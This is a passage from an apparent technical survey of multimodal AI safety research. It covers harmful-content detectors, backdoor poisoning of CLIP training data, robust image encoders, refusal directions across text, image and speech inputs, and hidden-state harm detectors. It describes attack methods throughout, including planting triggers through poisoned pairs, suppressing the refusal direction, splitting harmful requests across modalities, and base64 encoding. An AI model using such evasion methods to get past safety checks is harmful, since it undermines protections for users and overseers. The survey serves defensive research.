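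Image and text embeddings also differ by more than a constant shift. Yan, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *The Multi-Faceted Monosemanticity in Multimodal Representations*, sorted features extracted from CLIP by how strongly images activate them compared with text. Most responded to both, but some, such as those for repeating visual patterns, responded mainly to images, and others, such as those for strong emotion, responded mainly to text. Removing the text-dominant features lowered the average probability of the correct gender label from 0.709 to 0.639 for text but only from 0.834 to 0.828 for images. If harmfulness behaves like gender, a detector trained on text will rely partly on features that images barely activate. A language model's hidden states can also shift between modalities (modality-induced drift), but measuring CLIP's gap doesn't show how large that shift is.

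### UniSafe

*UniSafe* (Antar, Ador and colleagues, 2026) is designed to detect hateful memes even when the picture or the text is missing, for example because of a broken link. It trains its own shared space on top of CLIP's, using labelled examples of both images and text.

UniSafe uses fixed CLIP-type encoders to turn a meme's image and text into 512-dimensional vectors. Two small trained networks, one per modality, project these vectors into a 256-dimensional space. UniSafe then averages the two projected vectors, and a linear classifier uses the average to estimate the probability that the meme is hateful. If the image or text is missing, the classifier uses the remaining vector alone. To prepare for this, training randomly drops each modality 30% of the time but always keeps at least one. An optional loss term pulls a meme's two projected vectors together.

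Antar and colleagues trained UniSafe on 8,500 examples from the Hateful Memes dataset and tested it on 500 others. They report AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen hateful meme scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The baseline classifies the joined picture and text vectors, but switches to a separate single-modality classifier when an input is missing.

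| Available input | Baseline | UniSafe |
|---|---|---|
| Picture and text | 0.685 | 0.687 |
| Picture only | 0.652 | 0.651 |
| Text only | 0.646 | 0.649 |

One model therefore did about as well as three, though none did well. UniSafe classified only 58% of complete memes correctly. Without random dropping in training, its AUROC on pictures alone fell to 0.642. Removing the term that pulls the vectors together made almost no difference, so there is little evidence that closer alignment helped.

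UniSafe also cannot flag a harmful combination of a picture and text that it classifies as harmless separately. Because the classifier is linear, a meme's score before conversion to a probability is the average of the scores its picture and text would get alone. If both scores fall below the threshold, so does the average. The baseline doesn't have this limit but scored about the same, so averaging can't be the only obstacle.

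UniSafe was tested on images and text, separately and together. It uses a shared classifier but separate projection networks, all trained on hateful examples. The results are AUROC scores, which don't depend on a threshold, so they don't show whether one threshold would work for all three kinds of input.

### HyPE and HyPS

HyPE learns a boundary from benign prompts alone and treats any prompt outside it as harmful. Maljkovic, Briglia and colleagues built it to protect image generators and image search (*Harnessing Hyperbolic Geometry for Harmful Prompt Detection and Sanitization*, 2026). It uses the text encoder of HySAC, a version of CLIP introduced in *Hyperbolic Safety-Aware Vision-Language Models* (2025). HySAC places its vectors in hyperbolic space, where the available room grows exponentially with distance from the centre. This suits hierarchies, which have more items at each level.

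The distance between a prompt's vector z and the centre c is

d(z, c) = (1/√K) arccosh(−K⟨z, c⟩), with ⟨z, c⟩ = −z₀c₀ + z₁c₁ + … + zₙcₙ

K sets the curvature of the space. If K = 1, the centre is (1, 0, …, 0) and a prompt's distance from it is arccosh(z₀). A prompt with z₀ = 1.3 is 0.76 away, and one with z₀ = 2 is 1.32 away. With a radius R of 1, HyPE would pass the first and flag the second.

The radius is the only number that HyPE learns. For n benign training prompts at distances dᵢ, it minimises

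½R² + (1/(nν)) Σ max(0, dᵢ − R)

The first term shrinks the radius, and the second penalises benign prompts that fall outside it. Setting the derivative to zero shows that a fraction νR of the training prompts falls outside. Maljkovic and colleagues set ν to 0.0325, so a radius of 1 would exclude about 3% of the training prompts.

The detector as a whole depends on harmful examples. Its radius comes from benign prompts, but its encoder, HySAC, had already learned to separate safe from unsafe content by training on image-text pairs of both kinds.

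HyPE reached an F1 of 0.98 on test prompts from ViSU, the dataset that supplied its benign training prompts. On SneakyPrompt, a collection of similarly worded safe and harmful prompts, its F1 was 0.78, the same as an ordinary text classifier's. About a third of the prompts HyPE flagged there were benign. It passed 99% of ordinary photo captions but caught only 66% of the harmful prompts in another collection. At its strongest setting, an attack designed with knowledge of HyPE's boundary cut the share of harmful prompts caught from 99% to 12%, though the prompts also lost much of their harmful meaning.

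It is unclear how much hyperbolic geometry contributes. For a comparable detector on ordinary CLIP vectors, the paper reports a precision (the share of flagged prompts that are harmful) of 0.08, a recall (the share of harmful prompts flagged) of 0.96 and an F1 of 0.66. That precision and recall would give an F1 of 0.15, so at least one of the three numbers must be wrong.

HyPS edits the prompts that HyPE flags. It estimates each token's effect on HyPE's output by tracking how that output changes as the token embeddings move from a neutral baseline to their actual values, then adds up the effects within each word. HyPS can delete the most influential words or replace them with antonyms from a thesaurus, such as "clothed" for "naked". If the thesaurus has no antonym, a language model can suggest a safe word. HyPE accepted 85% of prompts after deletion and 65% after replacement with the language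 model's help, but this kind of replacement preserved more of the meaning.

Those figures depend on the same detector that chose the words, so image search is a more independent test. With 3,702 unsafe captions as queries, the top result was never safe. After HyPS edited the captions, the top result was safe about 49% of the time.

These tests gave HyPE and HyPS only text as input. Images appeared only as outputs or search results. HySAC also has an image encoder, so a developer could apply HyPE's radius to an uploaded image. But if images generally lie farther from the centre than text, the radius would flag harmless images.

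Some related methods change the encoders so that unsafe queries lead to safe results, and these have been tested on both text and images. *SafeR-CLIP* (2025) compares its method with the earlier Safe-CLIP. On one dataset, successful redirection rose from 35.4% to 79.5% for unsafe text and from 47.1% to 72.3% for unsafe images. On ViSU, it rose from 14.5% to 27.9% for text but only from 23.8% to 24.6% for images. The changes also reduced general ability, with average classification accuracy falling to 60.2% from the original CLIP's 74.3%. *ShieldCLIP* (2026) uses different training objectives depending on whether the text, the image or both are unsafe.

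### Backdoored training pairs

An attacker can plant a backdoor by adding altered image-caption pairs to the training data. The trained encoder then places any image that contains the attacker's trigger near a concept the attacker chose. Without the trigger, the encoder behaves normally, so ordinary testing may not reveal the problem. The review *Backdoor Attacks on Multi-modal Contrastive Learning* (2026) notes that a small number of altered pairs can be enough.

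*CLIP-Inspector* (2026) explains that defenders can inspect the data before training, the finished model, or each image during use. A shared space is especially useful for inspecting data, because a clean encoder can measure how well an image matches its caption. Poisoned pairs often don't match, but neither do many unpoisoned pairs collected from the web, and according to the review, attackers can choose pairs that look natural.

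*When Modalities Fail to Tango* (2026) studies a defender who has the training data and pretrained encoders but doesn't know the trigger, the target concept or the poisoned pairs. One of its measures is the false positive rate at the threshold that catches every poisoned pair. This test is demanding, but it is suitable if a few missed pairs could preserve the backdoor. If 1,500 of a million pairs were poisoned, a rate of 1% would discard 9,985 clean pairs, which a developer could easily do without, but a rate of 50% would discard about half the data.

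A defender can check a trained model for attacks by comparing it with another model. *Robust Defense Strategies for Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2025) describes comparing the objects that CLIP recognised in each image with those found by a segmentation model, which divides a picture into objects. CLIP's training data had included 1,500 poisoned samples, and disagreements between the two models pointed to possible triggers. The method depends on the segmentation model not having the same backdoor.

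A backdoor in CLIP doesn't always affect a language model that uses CLIP. If the image encoder is poisoned, the language model receives misleading vectors whenever the trigger appears. *CLIP-Inspector* examines attacks that alter learned prompts on the text side and leave both encoders intact. Such a backdoor would not affect LLaVA, which uses only CLIP's image encoder.

### Robust image encoders

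Developers can also train the image encoder to resist adversarial perturbations. Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Robust CLIP*, introduced FARE, which fine-tunes CLIP's image encoder without labels or captions. For each image x, it minimises

L = max ‖φ(z) − φ₀(x)‖², over all images z within ε of x

φ₀ is the original encoder, φ is the new one, and ε is the largest change allowed to any pixel value. Training repeatedly searches for the perturbation that moves an image's vector farthest from the original, then adjusts the encoder to reduce that distance. Because unaltered images keep nearly the same vectors, developers can swap the new encoder into LLaVA without retraining anything else. The fine-tuning took about 0.2% of the computation used to train CLIP originally.

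The table gives LLaVA-1.5's average score on two captioning and two question-answering tests. TeCoA is an earlier method that trains on labelled images. Both robust encoders were trained against pixel changes of up to 4 out of 255 brightness levels.

| Image encoder | Unaltered images | Changes up to 2 levels | Changes up to 4 levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 76.2 | 2.3 | 1.0 |
| TeCoA | 55.2 | 33.1 | 24.0 |
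| FARE | 65.0 | 36.2 | 26.3 |

FARE recovered a good part of the lost performance but scored 11 points lower on unaltered images. Recent methods improve on it, some only slightly. *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model* (2026) reports question-answering accuracy that is on average 1.4% higher than FARE's under changes of up to 8 levels. *Unifying Adversarially Robust Model Experts in Vision-Language Models* (2026) finds that TeCoA resists attacks better on ImageNet, a standard image collection, while FARE does better elsewhere. It combines the two approaches. *What Makes VLMs Robust?* (2026) focuses on the loss of accuracy on unaltered images. Its methods kept 64–67% accuracy on these images, compared with 49–56% for earlier methods.

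Keeping the new vectors close to CLIP's may limit protection. Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, dropped this requirement. They trained LLaVA's projector and language model to work with encoders that had already learned from large numbers of adversarial images with captions. Under strong attacks, question-answering accuracy was 11.7% higher on average than with drop-in encoders such as FARE. The models also produced much less toxic text when perturbed images accompanied harmful prompts, although they had not been trained against jailbreaks.

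Malik and colleagues also tried adversarial training on a LLaVA model with the ordinary CLIP encoder. Performance got worse on both clean and attacked images, although the same training helped when the encoder was already robust. They conclude that perturbations do most of their damage in the encoder, before the language model receives the image. For this type of attack, protecting the encoder also protects the language model, and training the language model is a poor substitute.

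FARE's scores show that the protection is partial even against perturbations. Some attacks on newer models may also bypass it, because FARE's loss constrains only the encoder's final output. Qwen3-VL, for example, also uses features from three intermediate levels of its encoder.

A robust image encoder gives less protection against attacks that depend on meaning. Like a denoiser, it should preserve legible writing, so the language model still has to refuse a harmful request that appears in a picture. Typed jailbreaks bypass the image encoder.

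## Does a model treat the same request alike when it arrives as text, picture or sound?

A model's refusal training is mostly on text. It can carry over to pictures and speech only if the backbone represents a pictured or spoken request much as it represents a typed one, and if that representation keeps the part that leads to refusal.

### The semantic hub hypothesis

*The Semantic Hub Hypothesis* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2024) proposes that the middle layers of a language model represent meaning in one common space, whatever the form of the input. The early layers convert Chinese text, computer code or an image into this space, and the last layers convert the result into the required output. The name comes from a neuroscience theory that brain regions for sight, hearing and other senses feed a central hub that stores meaning.

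Finding similar hidden states for a sentence and its translation would not establish this, because unrelated inputs can have similar hidden states too. Wu and colleagues therefore test relative similarity. Let M(a) be the hidden state for an input a. Let b be an input with the same meaning in another form, and u an unrelated input in the same form as b. The hypothesis predicts that

sim(M(a), M(b)) > sim(M(a), M(u))

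On 5,260 English sentences with professional Chinese translations, this held on average in all four language models tested, most clearly in the middle layers. It held even for BLOOM, whose training data has no dominant language. Arithmetic gave a similar result. "5+3" was closer to expressions with the same value, such as "two plus six", than to expressions with a different value, even though "5+3" and "two plus six" share no digits or words.

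A second test reads hidden states as words. A language model's final step converts the last hidden state into probabilities for the next token, and the logit lens applies that step to earlier layers. Wu and colleagues gave 1,000 passages from Chinese Wikipedia to Llama-3. Between about layers 17 and 31, its hidden states were closer to the English translation of the next word than to the Chinese word itself. In Baichuan-2, a model trained mainly on Chinese, the pattern was reversed. Hidden states in the common space are therefore closer to words in whichever language dominated the training data.

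Images and sound behaved similarly. In LLaVA and in SALMONN, a model that takes audio, hidden states were often closest to English words that matched the content of the picture or recording. When Wu and colleagues altered hidden states using the dominant type of data, usually English, the outputs for other types of input changed as expected. This causal evidence indicates that the model uses the common space, whereas similarity alone could be a by-product of training.

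The hypothesis is compatible with large differences between modalities. Even with a constant shift between pictures and text, like the gap in CLIP's space, a picture of a dog would usually be closer to the word "dog" than to the word "car", so the model would pass the similarity test.

### The refusal direction

A model can represent a harmful request correctly and still answer it, so researchers also look for the part of the hidden state that accompanies refusal. Arditi and colleagues reported in 2024 that refusal in language models depends on a single direction in the hidden states. D'Incà, Sebe and Mancini note in *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety* (2026) that attackers with access to a model's internals can remove refusals by suppressing this direction.

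The direction is a difference between two average hidden states. If A and B are contrasting sets of inputs, and h(x) is the hidden state for input x, usually at the last position of a given layer, then

r = mean of h(x) over A − mean of h(x) over B

The dot product h(x)·r then measures how far an input x lies towards set A. This value, sometimes divided by the length of r, is called the input's projection onto r.

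Researchers studying multimodal models disagree about what A and B should contain. *Safety Geometry Collapse in Multimodal LLMs and Adaptive Drift Correction* (Guo, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compares harmful requests only with other harmful requests, while two other teams compare them with benign ones.

| Study | Set A | Set B |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | All harmful requests | All benign requests |
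| Guo and colleagues | Harmful requests that the model refused | Harmful requests that the model answered |
| D'Incà and colleagues | Harmful requests that the model refused | Benign requests that the model answered |

The choice of contrast matters if a model represents harmfulness and refusal separately, as reported in a 2025 study cited by D'Incà and colleagues. In a simplified example, two numbers describe a hidden state, the first for harmfulness and the second for refusal. A refused harmful request is at (1, 1), an answered harmful request at (1, 0) and an answered benign request at (0, 0). Guo and colleagues' contrast then gives (0, 1), which is refusal alone. D'Incà and colleagues' contrast gives (1, 1), which mixes harmfulness and refusal and is 45 degrees from the refusal direction. Wang and colleagues' contrast gives nearly the same mixture if the model refuses nearly every harmful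 request.

Comparing refused harmful requests with answered ones comes closer to isolating the decision to refuse, but it can leave very few examples in one set. If a model refused 97% of 520 harmful requests, the average for the answered ones would be based on about 16 examples. Two papers can therefore use "the refusal direction" to describe different vectors, one noisier than the other.

### AdvBench-Omni

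Most comparisons between modalities change a request's content as well as its form. For example, an image generator that illustrates a written request may add details or leave out the harmful part. In February 2026, Wang and colleagues, who also developed the OmniSteer method for steering models towards refusal, published AdvBench-Omni, a dataset designed to keep the meaning the same across modalities.

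The dataset starts from AdvBench, a standard collection of 520 harmful instructions, and presents each in 11 versions. Some versions put the whole request in one modality: text, black letters on a white picture, a video of the written words, or synthetic speech. Others split it across two or three modalities. For example, the text may mention "the thing in the image" while the picture contains the word that makes the request harmful. Wang and colleagues made the same versions of 500 benign requests, for a total of 11,220 inputs.

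Qwen2.5-Omni-7B treated complete requests much alike in every modality, provided that the picture or video simply displayed the words. It refused 97% of requests made in a single modality, but about 75% of those split across two. MiniCPM-o-2.6 refused about 50% of the split requests. In another test, without the system prompt that normally precedes a conversation, the Qwen model refused 84% of requests that combined text with speech, 79% with a picture and 74% with video.

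The team then computed a separate refusal vector for each version and compared it with the one for text.

| Version of the request | Cosine similarity to the text vector | Length relative to the text vector |
|---|---|---|
| Picture | 0.941 | 0.948 |
| Speech | 0.974 | 1.007 |
| Video | 0.896 | 0.853 |
| Split between text and another modality | 0.73–0.86 | 0.45–0.72 |

The length of a refusal vector is the distance between the model's average representations of harmful and benign requests. A shorter vector for split requests means the model represents harmful and benign ones more similarly. The vectors for split requests also point 31 to 43 degrees away from the text vector.

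To follow refusal through the layers, Wang and colleagues define the refusal strength of an input x as

p(x) = (h(x) − b)·v / ‖v‖²

Here b is the average hidden state for benign text and v is the text refusal vector. The average benign text scores 0 and the average harmful text scores 1. Requests made entirely in one modality stayed above 0.9 after layer 16. Requests split across modalities rose to about 0.95 at layer 12, then fell abruptly and recovered only to about 0.7. The team calls this fall "mid-layer dissolution".

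By contrast, the cosine similarity between the whole hidden state for split requests and that for their text versions dropped to about 0.80 between layers 5 and 17, then recovered to about 0.90. A split request can thus end up closely resembling its text version overall while lacking much of the signal associated with refusal, so high overall similarity between modalities is weak evidence that refusal will transfer.

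Wang and colleagues also asked whether the signal weakened because the refusal vector shrank or because it turned. If ρ is a vector's relative length and θ its angle to the text vector, its projection onto the text vector is ρ cos θ, as a share of the text vector's length. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

log(ρ cos θ) = log ρ + log cos θ

They attribute 88.3% of the variance to length and 9.8% to direction. The exact split is uncertain because their appendix gives a different formula, which adds the variance in the hidden states' length to the variance in their cosine similarity to the text vector. These two variances are on different scales, and the first is calculated from the length of hidden states rather than refusal vectors.

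The published ranges allow a rough check of the claim that shrinking mattered more than turning. If the shortest vector was also the one that turned most, its projection was 0.45 (length) × 0.73 (direction), or about 0.33. The logarithms of these factors are −0.80 and −0.31, so shrinking accounts for about 72% of the loss. The other ends of the ranges give about 69%. These are shares of the loss rather than of the variance, but they support the claim, and they suggest that turning was not negligible.

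Principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of vectors varies most, gave a similar result. Wang and colleagues applied it to seven refusal vectors, four from single modalities and three from split requests. The first component accounted for about 80% of the variation and separated long vectors from short ones. The second separated text and speech from pictures and video. They conclude that all modalities share one refusal direction and that each adds its own bias. With only seven vectors, the analysis describes the data more than it tests that conclusion.

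All these measurements are correlational and come from a single model. They also don't show whether refusal weakened because the request mixed modalities or because it was split. The model has to piece a split request together, and it might also refuse less often if both pieces were text. AdvBench-Omni has no text-only split requests to test this. Wang and colleagues acknowledge the concern and suggest comparing split requests with inputs in which every modality carries the full request. They argue that the pattern is too consistent across pairs of modalities to be the result of confusion, but the difficulty of piecing requests together could also produce a consistent pattern.

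In one experiment, adding the text refusal vector to the hidden states made the model refuse more of the split requests, so the direction still influences behaviour when modalities mix. However, adding the vector would probably increase refusals whatever had reduced them, so the experiment doesn't establish that the shorter vector caused the drop in refusals.

### Modality-induced drift

In May 2026, Guo and colleagues gave an account based on where inputs lie in the space. They began with pairs of inputs that express the same harmful intent, one as text (x_t) and the other in a different modality or a combination (x_o). The average displacement from the first to the second is

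g_raw = mean of [h(x_o) − h(x_t)] over all pairs

The pairs came from 472 harmful intents in Omni-SafetyBench, a benchmark that presents each intent in 24 forms. Guo and colleagues then removed the part of the displacement that lies along the refusal direction r:

g = g_raw − (g_raw·r / ‖r‖²) r

For example, if r is (2, 0) and g_raw is (1, 3), removing the part of g_raw that lies along r gives g = (0, 3). This step, called orthogonalisation, puts g at right angles to r, so modality and refusal can be studied as separate coordinates. An input's projection onto g gives its drift, and its projection onto r gives its tendency towards refusal.

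They next asked how well the refusal coordinate separates harmful requests that the model refused from those it answered, among inputs with similar drift. Their measure, conditional refusal separability, uses a standard statistic called the silhouette. For each input, let a be its average distance from the other inputs in its own group, and b its average distance from the inputs in the other group. The silhouette is the average of

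(b − a) / max(a, b)

If two refused requests have refusal coordinates of 4 and 5, and two answered requests have coordinates of 1 and 2, the silhouette is 0.66. If the refused requests are instead at 2 and 4 and the answered ones at 1 and 3, the groups overlap and the silhouette is −0.25.

As drift increased, separability fell and the attack success rate rose in all three models tested: Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, MiniCPM-o-4.5 and Qwen3-Omni-30B. The paper calls this pattern "safety geometry collapse". In MiniCPM-o-4.5, image-only inputs drifted furthest.

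The link between drift and attack success is correlational. Guo and colleagues found that inputs from the same modality cluster within a characteristic range of drift, so comparing high and low drift largely means comparing modalities. Attacks may succeed more often with images for some other reason, such as a lack of harmful images in safety training. Within a modality, an input's drift also had little relation to whether the model refused it. Drift may help explain why a model handles images worse than speech, but it is little help in predicting which harmful images will succeed.

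They next tested whether g had a causal effect by subtracting λg from the hidden states at every layer while the model processed an input, where λ sets the strength. Because g is at right angles to r, the subtraction does not itself move a hidden state towards refusal in that layer. Even so, the attack success rate generally fell as λ rose. In Qwen3-Omni, refused and answered requests also became easier to separate.

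After a small subtraction in earlier layers, the projection onto the refusal direction grew in the middle and late layers. It grew much more for harmful inputs than for benign ones, and most for harmful requests that the model had originally answered. The model seems to have retained the ability to refuse these requests, but the drift kept later layers from using it. ReGap, the defence that Guo and colleagues propose, relies on the later layers' response to the subtraction.

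Two findings count against the alternative explanation that subtracting a large vector simply damages the model, so that it gives fewer useful answers of any kind. On Omni-SafetyBench, the attack success rate covers only answers that show the model understood the request, which excludes gibberish. Small values of λ also sometimes improved performance on harmless tasks, although large values reduced it. A comparison with random vectors of the same length would strengthen the case.

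Guo and colleagues also computed a separate refusal direction for each modality. The directions were highly similar in the later layers, especially the final one. Guo and colleagues note that random vectors in such a large space would be almost at right angles, but this is a weak comparison for the final layer, which determines the next word. Refusals in every modality tend to begin with the same few words, such as "I'm sorry", and this alone could make the directions similar there.

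For unmodified models, their attack success rates on Omni-SafetyBench were 82–86% for images, 21–58% for speech and only 13–43% for omni-modal inputs. Wang and colleagues had found the reverse on AdvBench-Omni, where models almost always refused complete requests in pictures but refused mixed inputs less often. The two studies used different models, scoring and inputs. Omni-SafetyBench uses a range of visual and audio transformations, whereas AdvBench-Omni displays the words plainly and splits them between modalities. The way a picture expresses a request may therefore matter more than the number of modalities involved.

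### Images that resemble refused text

D'Incà and colleagues tested in June 2026 whether a refusal direction computed from text alone works on images. They took it from 100 malicious instructions and 100 ordinary ones, leaving out any that the model did not refuse or accept as expected. They then asked Gemma 3, Qwen3-VL and InternVL 3.5 to caption safe and unsafe images while they altered the hidden states at one layer:

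h′ = h + α(h·d)d

Here d is the refusal direction scaled to length 1. Setting α = 1 doubles the part of the hidden state that lies along d. A component of 3, towards refusal, becomes 6, and one of −2, towards acceptance, becomes −4. If the direction worked equally well on images, unsafe images would move towards refusal and safe ones towards acceptance.

At most layers, the models refused more unsafe images than safe ones, so the text direction carries some information about images. But they also refused many safe images. Steering Gemma 3 at layer 10 made it refuse 96.4% of safe queries. The experiment is causal in the sense that the steering produced the refusals.

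To find out why, D'Incà and colleagues examined 2D plots of Gemma 3's hidden states and found that safe and unsafe images both projected strongly onto the text refusal direction. They measured how well this direction separated the two groups by taking the average cosine similarity between unsafe images and the refusal direction, then subtracting the average for safe images. For example, if unsafe images averaged 0.42 and safe images 0.40, the separation score would be only 0.02, even though both groups aligned strongly with the refusal direction. The actual score was close to zero in Gemma 3 and only slightly higher in the other two models.

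Their explanation is that an image's hidden state contains a large component common to all images, which happens to point towards refusal. Call this component m and the part that depends on the image's content s. The projection is then

h·d = m·d + s·d

If m·d is 5 and s·d is 1 for an unsafe image and −1 for a safe one, their projections are 6 and 4. Both are positive, so steering pushes both images towards refusal. Subtracting m leaves 1 and −1, which have the correct signs.

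D'Incà and colleagues estimated m by averaging the hidden states for randomly coloured images with no meaningful content. Subtracting this average, which they call centring, raised the separation score across layers in all three models. They also tested centring with MARS, their steering method. Molmo2, another vision-language model, refused 99.2% of safe images and 97.1% of unsafe ones under MARS without centring, and 7.3% and 68.1% with it. The effect on safe images was much smaller for Gemma 3, where refusals fell from 4.0% to 1.3%, so the strength of the common component evidently depends on the model and the layer.

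These results explain why a tool built from text goes wrong on images, but not why an unmodified model answers harmful requests in images. Without steering, Gemma 3 refused only 0.1% of safe images and 18.2% of unsafe ones, although the hidden states of both lay towards refusal. MARS uses centring only to calculate how far to steer, and the model still processes the full image component. A large projection onto the text direction evidently isn't enough to make the model refuse an image.

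The direction may also include incidental differences between the two text collections, such as style or length, and images might align with those differences. The study does not directly compare the same request across modalities, because captioning an unsafe picture is a different task from answering a harmful request.

### How the three accounts fit together

The three accounts describe different parts of a displacement, so they can all be true of one model. In the invented example below, the first coordinate measures position along the text refusal direction, and the second at right angles to it. For simplicity, the example assumes that all three teams would find the same refusal direction.

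| Average input | Along the refusal direction | At right angles |
|---|---|---|
| Benign text | 0 | 0 |
| Harmful text | 10 | 0 |
| Benign picture | 4 | 6 |
| Harmful picture | 9 | 6 |

The refusal vector is 10 units long for text but only 5 for pictures, where it runs from 4 to 9. Wang and colleagues describe this shrinking. Pictures also lie 6 units from text at right angles to the refusal direction, which is the drift that Guo and colleagues measure. Benign pictures already lie 4 units towards refusal, which is the component that D'Incà and colleagues found.

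The drift vector cannot show that last effect, because orthogonalisation removes any movement along the refusal direction. In the example, it changes the raw displacement between harmful text and harmful pictures from (−1, 6) to (0, 6). Guo and colleagues also computed drift from harmful requests only, so the vector would not reflect how benign pictures move. The lack of a refusal component in their drift vector is therefore not evidence against the diagnosis by D'Incà and colleagues.

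The example also shows how two seemingly conflicting claims can both be true. According to Guo and colleagues, an earlier method called ShiftDC is based on the assumption that adding an image shifts the model's representation of a harmful request towards safety. D'Incà and colleagues found that images lie towards refusal. In the example, harmful inputs move slightly towards safety, from 10 to 9, while benign inputs move towards refusal, from 0 to 4.

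The refusal vector is the difference between harmful and benign pictures, so it shrinks only if the two groups move differently. A uniform drift would not change its length but could still weaken refusal, because later layers learned from text to respond to hidden states in one region and may respond less to the same difference elsewhere. The drift-subtraction experiment fits this explanation, since the refusal signal grew again in later layers once hidden states moved back towards the text region.

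The figures from Wang and colleagues also allow for the image component. Split harmful requests had a refusal strength of about 0.7 in the late layers. These requests' own refusal vectors can account for at most 0.72 × 0.86, or about 0.62, of this. The rest would have to come from split benign requests already lying somewhat towards refusal. This is only suggestive, because the gap is small and the two figures are rounded and may come from different layers.

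Of the three accounts, drift has the most direct causal evidence as a reason that models answer harmful requests in forms other than text. Removing the drift reduced those answers, even though nothing was added to push the models towards refusal. The evidence for the image component is also causal, but it concerns errors in steering. The evidence for shrinking is only correlational so far. The three teams analysed different models, so the relative size of the three effects within any one model is unknown.

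## Can one detector read harmful intent from hidden states, whatever the input type?

A model can answer a harmful request even though its hidden states contain signs that the request is harmful. Drift, for example, seems to weaken refusal without erasing those signs. A detector could read them and flag the request when the model would not refuse.

OmniGuard, HiddenDetect, Representational Contrastive Scoring and SALLIE all detect harmful intent from hidden states in more than one modality. They leave the backbone unchanged, and each can classify an input before the model writes its answer. They differ in which layers they use, how they score a hidden state and how much of the detector stays the same across modalities.

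### OmniGuard and the U-Score

A model's general training covers far more languages and formats than its safety training, so an attacker can make a request in a form that the model understands but has not learned to refuse. *OMNIGUARD* (Verma, Hines et al., 2025) looks for a layer that represents the same content similarly in every form, then trains a classifier on that layer. The paper was presented at EMNLP 2025 as *MULTIGUARD*.

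They choose the layer with a universality score, or U-Score. For N English sentences and their translations,

U = (1/N) Σᵢ cos(eᵢ, lᵢ) − (1/(N(N − 1))) Σ cos(eᵢ, lⱼ), with the second sum over all i ≠ j

Here eᵢ is the hidden state for sentence i, averaged over its tokens, and lᵢ is the same average for its translation. For other modalities, the pairs are captions and their images, or transcripts and their recordings.

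Suppose two photos each have a caption. At one layer, the captions have similarities of 0.80 and 0.70 to their own photos and 0.50 and 0.40 to the wrong ones, so U is 0.75 − 0.45 = 0.30. At another layer, the similarities are 0.96 and 0.94 for the right photos and 0.93 for both wrong ones, so U is 0.95 − 0.93 = 0.02. OmniGuard would use the first layer, even though captions are less similar to their own photos there, because that layer better separates matching pairs from mismatched ones. The semantic hub hypothesis relies on the same kind of relative comparison.

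The classifier is a small network with two hidden layers of 512 and 256 units. Verma and colleagues trained one for each modality.

| Modality | Model | Layer | Training data | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Llama-3.3-70B | 57 of 81 | 2,800 English examples and their translations | 86.4% on multilingual sets, 84.9% on translated sets |
| Images | Molmo-7B | 22 of 28 | 3,024 harmful and 517 benign image-text pairs | 95.4% on images with a question, 79.8% on disguised writing in images |
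| Speech | LLaMA-Omni 8B | 21 of 32 | The English text examples, converted to speech | 93.1% |

These results support using the same recipe for each modality, but they don't show that one detector can handle them all. Each modality has its own base model, classifier and training data, and no classifier was tested on another modality's inputs. The text classifier did transfer between languages. It was trained on about half of a set of 73 languages, which included 20 ciphers or other encodings, and averaged 81.9% on the rest.

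The U-Score measures shared meaning, not harm, so the layer with the highest score may not be the best one for detecting danger. On four sets of toxic and harmless text, detection was 73.4% accurate with the chosen layer, 57, compared with 64.4% for layer 10, 68.3% for layer 75 and 59.1% for the last layer. This supports the choice, but the comparison covers only text and three other layers.

OmniGuard caught between 98.8% and 100% of harmful requests written in images when the text was rotated or mirrored, or its words were replaced or rearranged. It caught 0.4% when the text was in base64, an encoding that turns data into a string of letters and digits. Verma and colleagues acknowledge that the detector may fail on inputs that the underlying model, here Molmo, does not understand. If Molmo cannot decode the string, the attack may also fail, and missing it would do little harm. But detection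 rates don't measure whether Molmo would have complied.

Most of the test sets also appear to contain no benign inputs. A HarmBench classifier, one of the comparison systems, scored about 0.1% or less on five of the seven translated text sets, but 49% and 50% on the other two. A classifier that flags almost nothing would score this way if the five sets were entirely harmful and the other two were half benign. By the same reasoning, four of the six multilingual sets are entirely harmful. The image sets are collections of attacks, and OmniGuard would be very unlikely to score 0.4% on the base64 set if that set included many benign pictures.

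On a set without benign inputs, accuracy is the share of attacks caught, so a detector that flagged everything would score 100%. On the four text sets that do seem to include benign inputs, OmniGuard's accuracy was 69–77%, well below its headline averages. Only one speech set includes benign inputs, and on it the speech version scored 82.0% and the text version 93.2%. Yet the speech version caught more attacks than the text version on four of the five entirely harmful sets. It may flag more inputs, both harmful and benign, although the two versions also use different models.

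OmniGuard took 0.04 seconds on AdvBench, apparently for all 520 prompts, while the fastest separate guard model took 4.85 seconds. The comparison leaves out the time needed to compute the hidden states, which an operator would have to count if they ran Molmo only to guard another model.

### HiddenDetect

Jiang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *HiddenDetect*, use the model's own vocabulary as a common scale for text and images. They first collect words that the model often uses when it refuses harmful image-text prompts, such as "sorry", "unfortunately" and "illegal". Then they apply the logit lens and add any new refusal words that appear among the five top-scoring tokens. The refusal vector r has a 1 for each word on the list and a 0 for every other word. At layer l, the detector computes

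F(l) = cos(W·h(l), r)

where h(l) is the hidden state at the last position and W is the matrix that converts hidden states to vocabulary scores.

With a vocabulary of only "sorry", "illegal", "cake" and "oven", r would be (1, 1, 0, 0). If a harmful request produced the scores (3, 1, 0, 0), F would be 0.89. A request for a recipe might produce (1, 0, 3, 0), giving an F of 0.22. This refusal vector represents a list of words, unlike the kind of refusal direction described earlier.

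To choose the layers, Jiang and colleagues compare the average F of safe and unsafe prompts in a small set that includes text, pictures of writing and ordinary pictures. They use all layers from the first to the last where the gap between the two averages is larger than in the model's final layer. In LLaVA-1.6, these are layers 16 to 29. The detector then computes the area under F across these layers, which is roughly the sum of the values, and flags the input if the area exceeds a threshold. Using only the other layers lowered AUROC on pictures of written requests from 0.83 to 0.50, which is no better than guessing.

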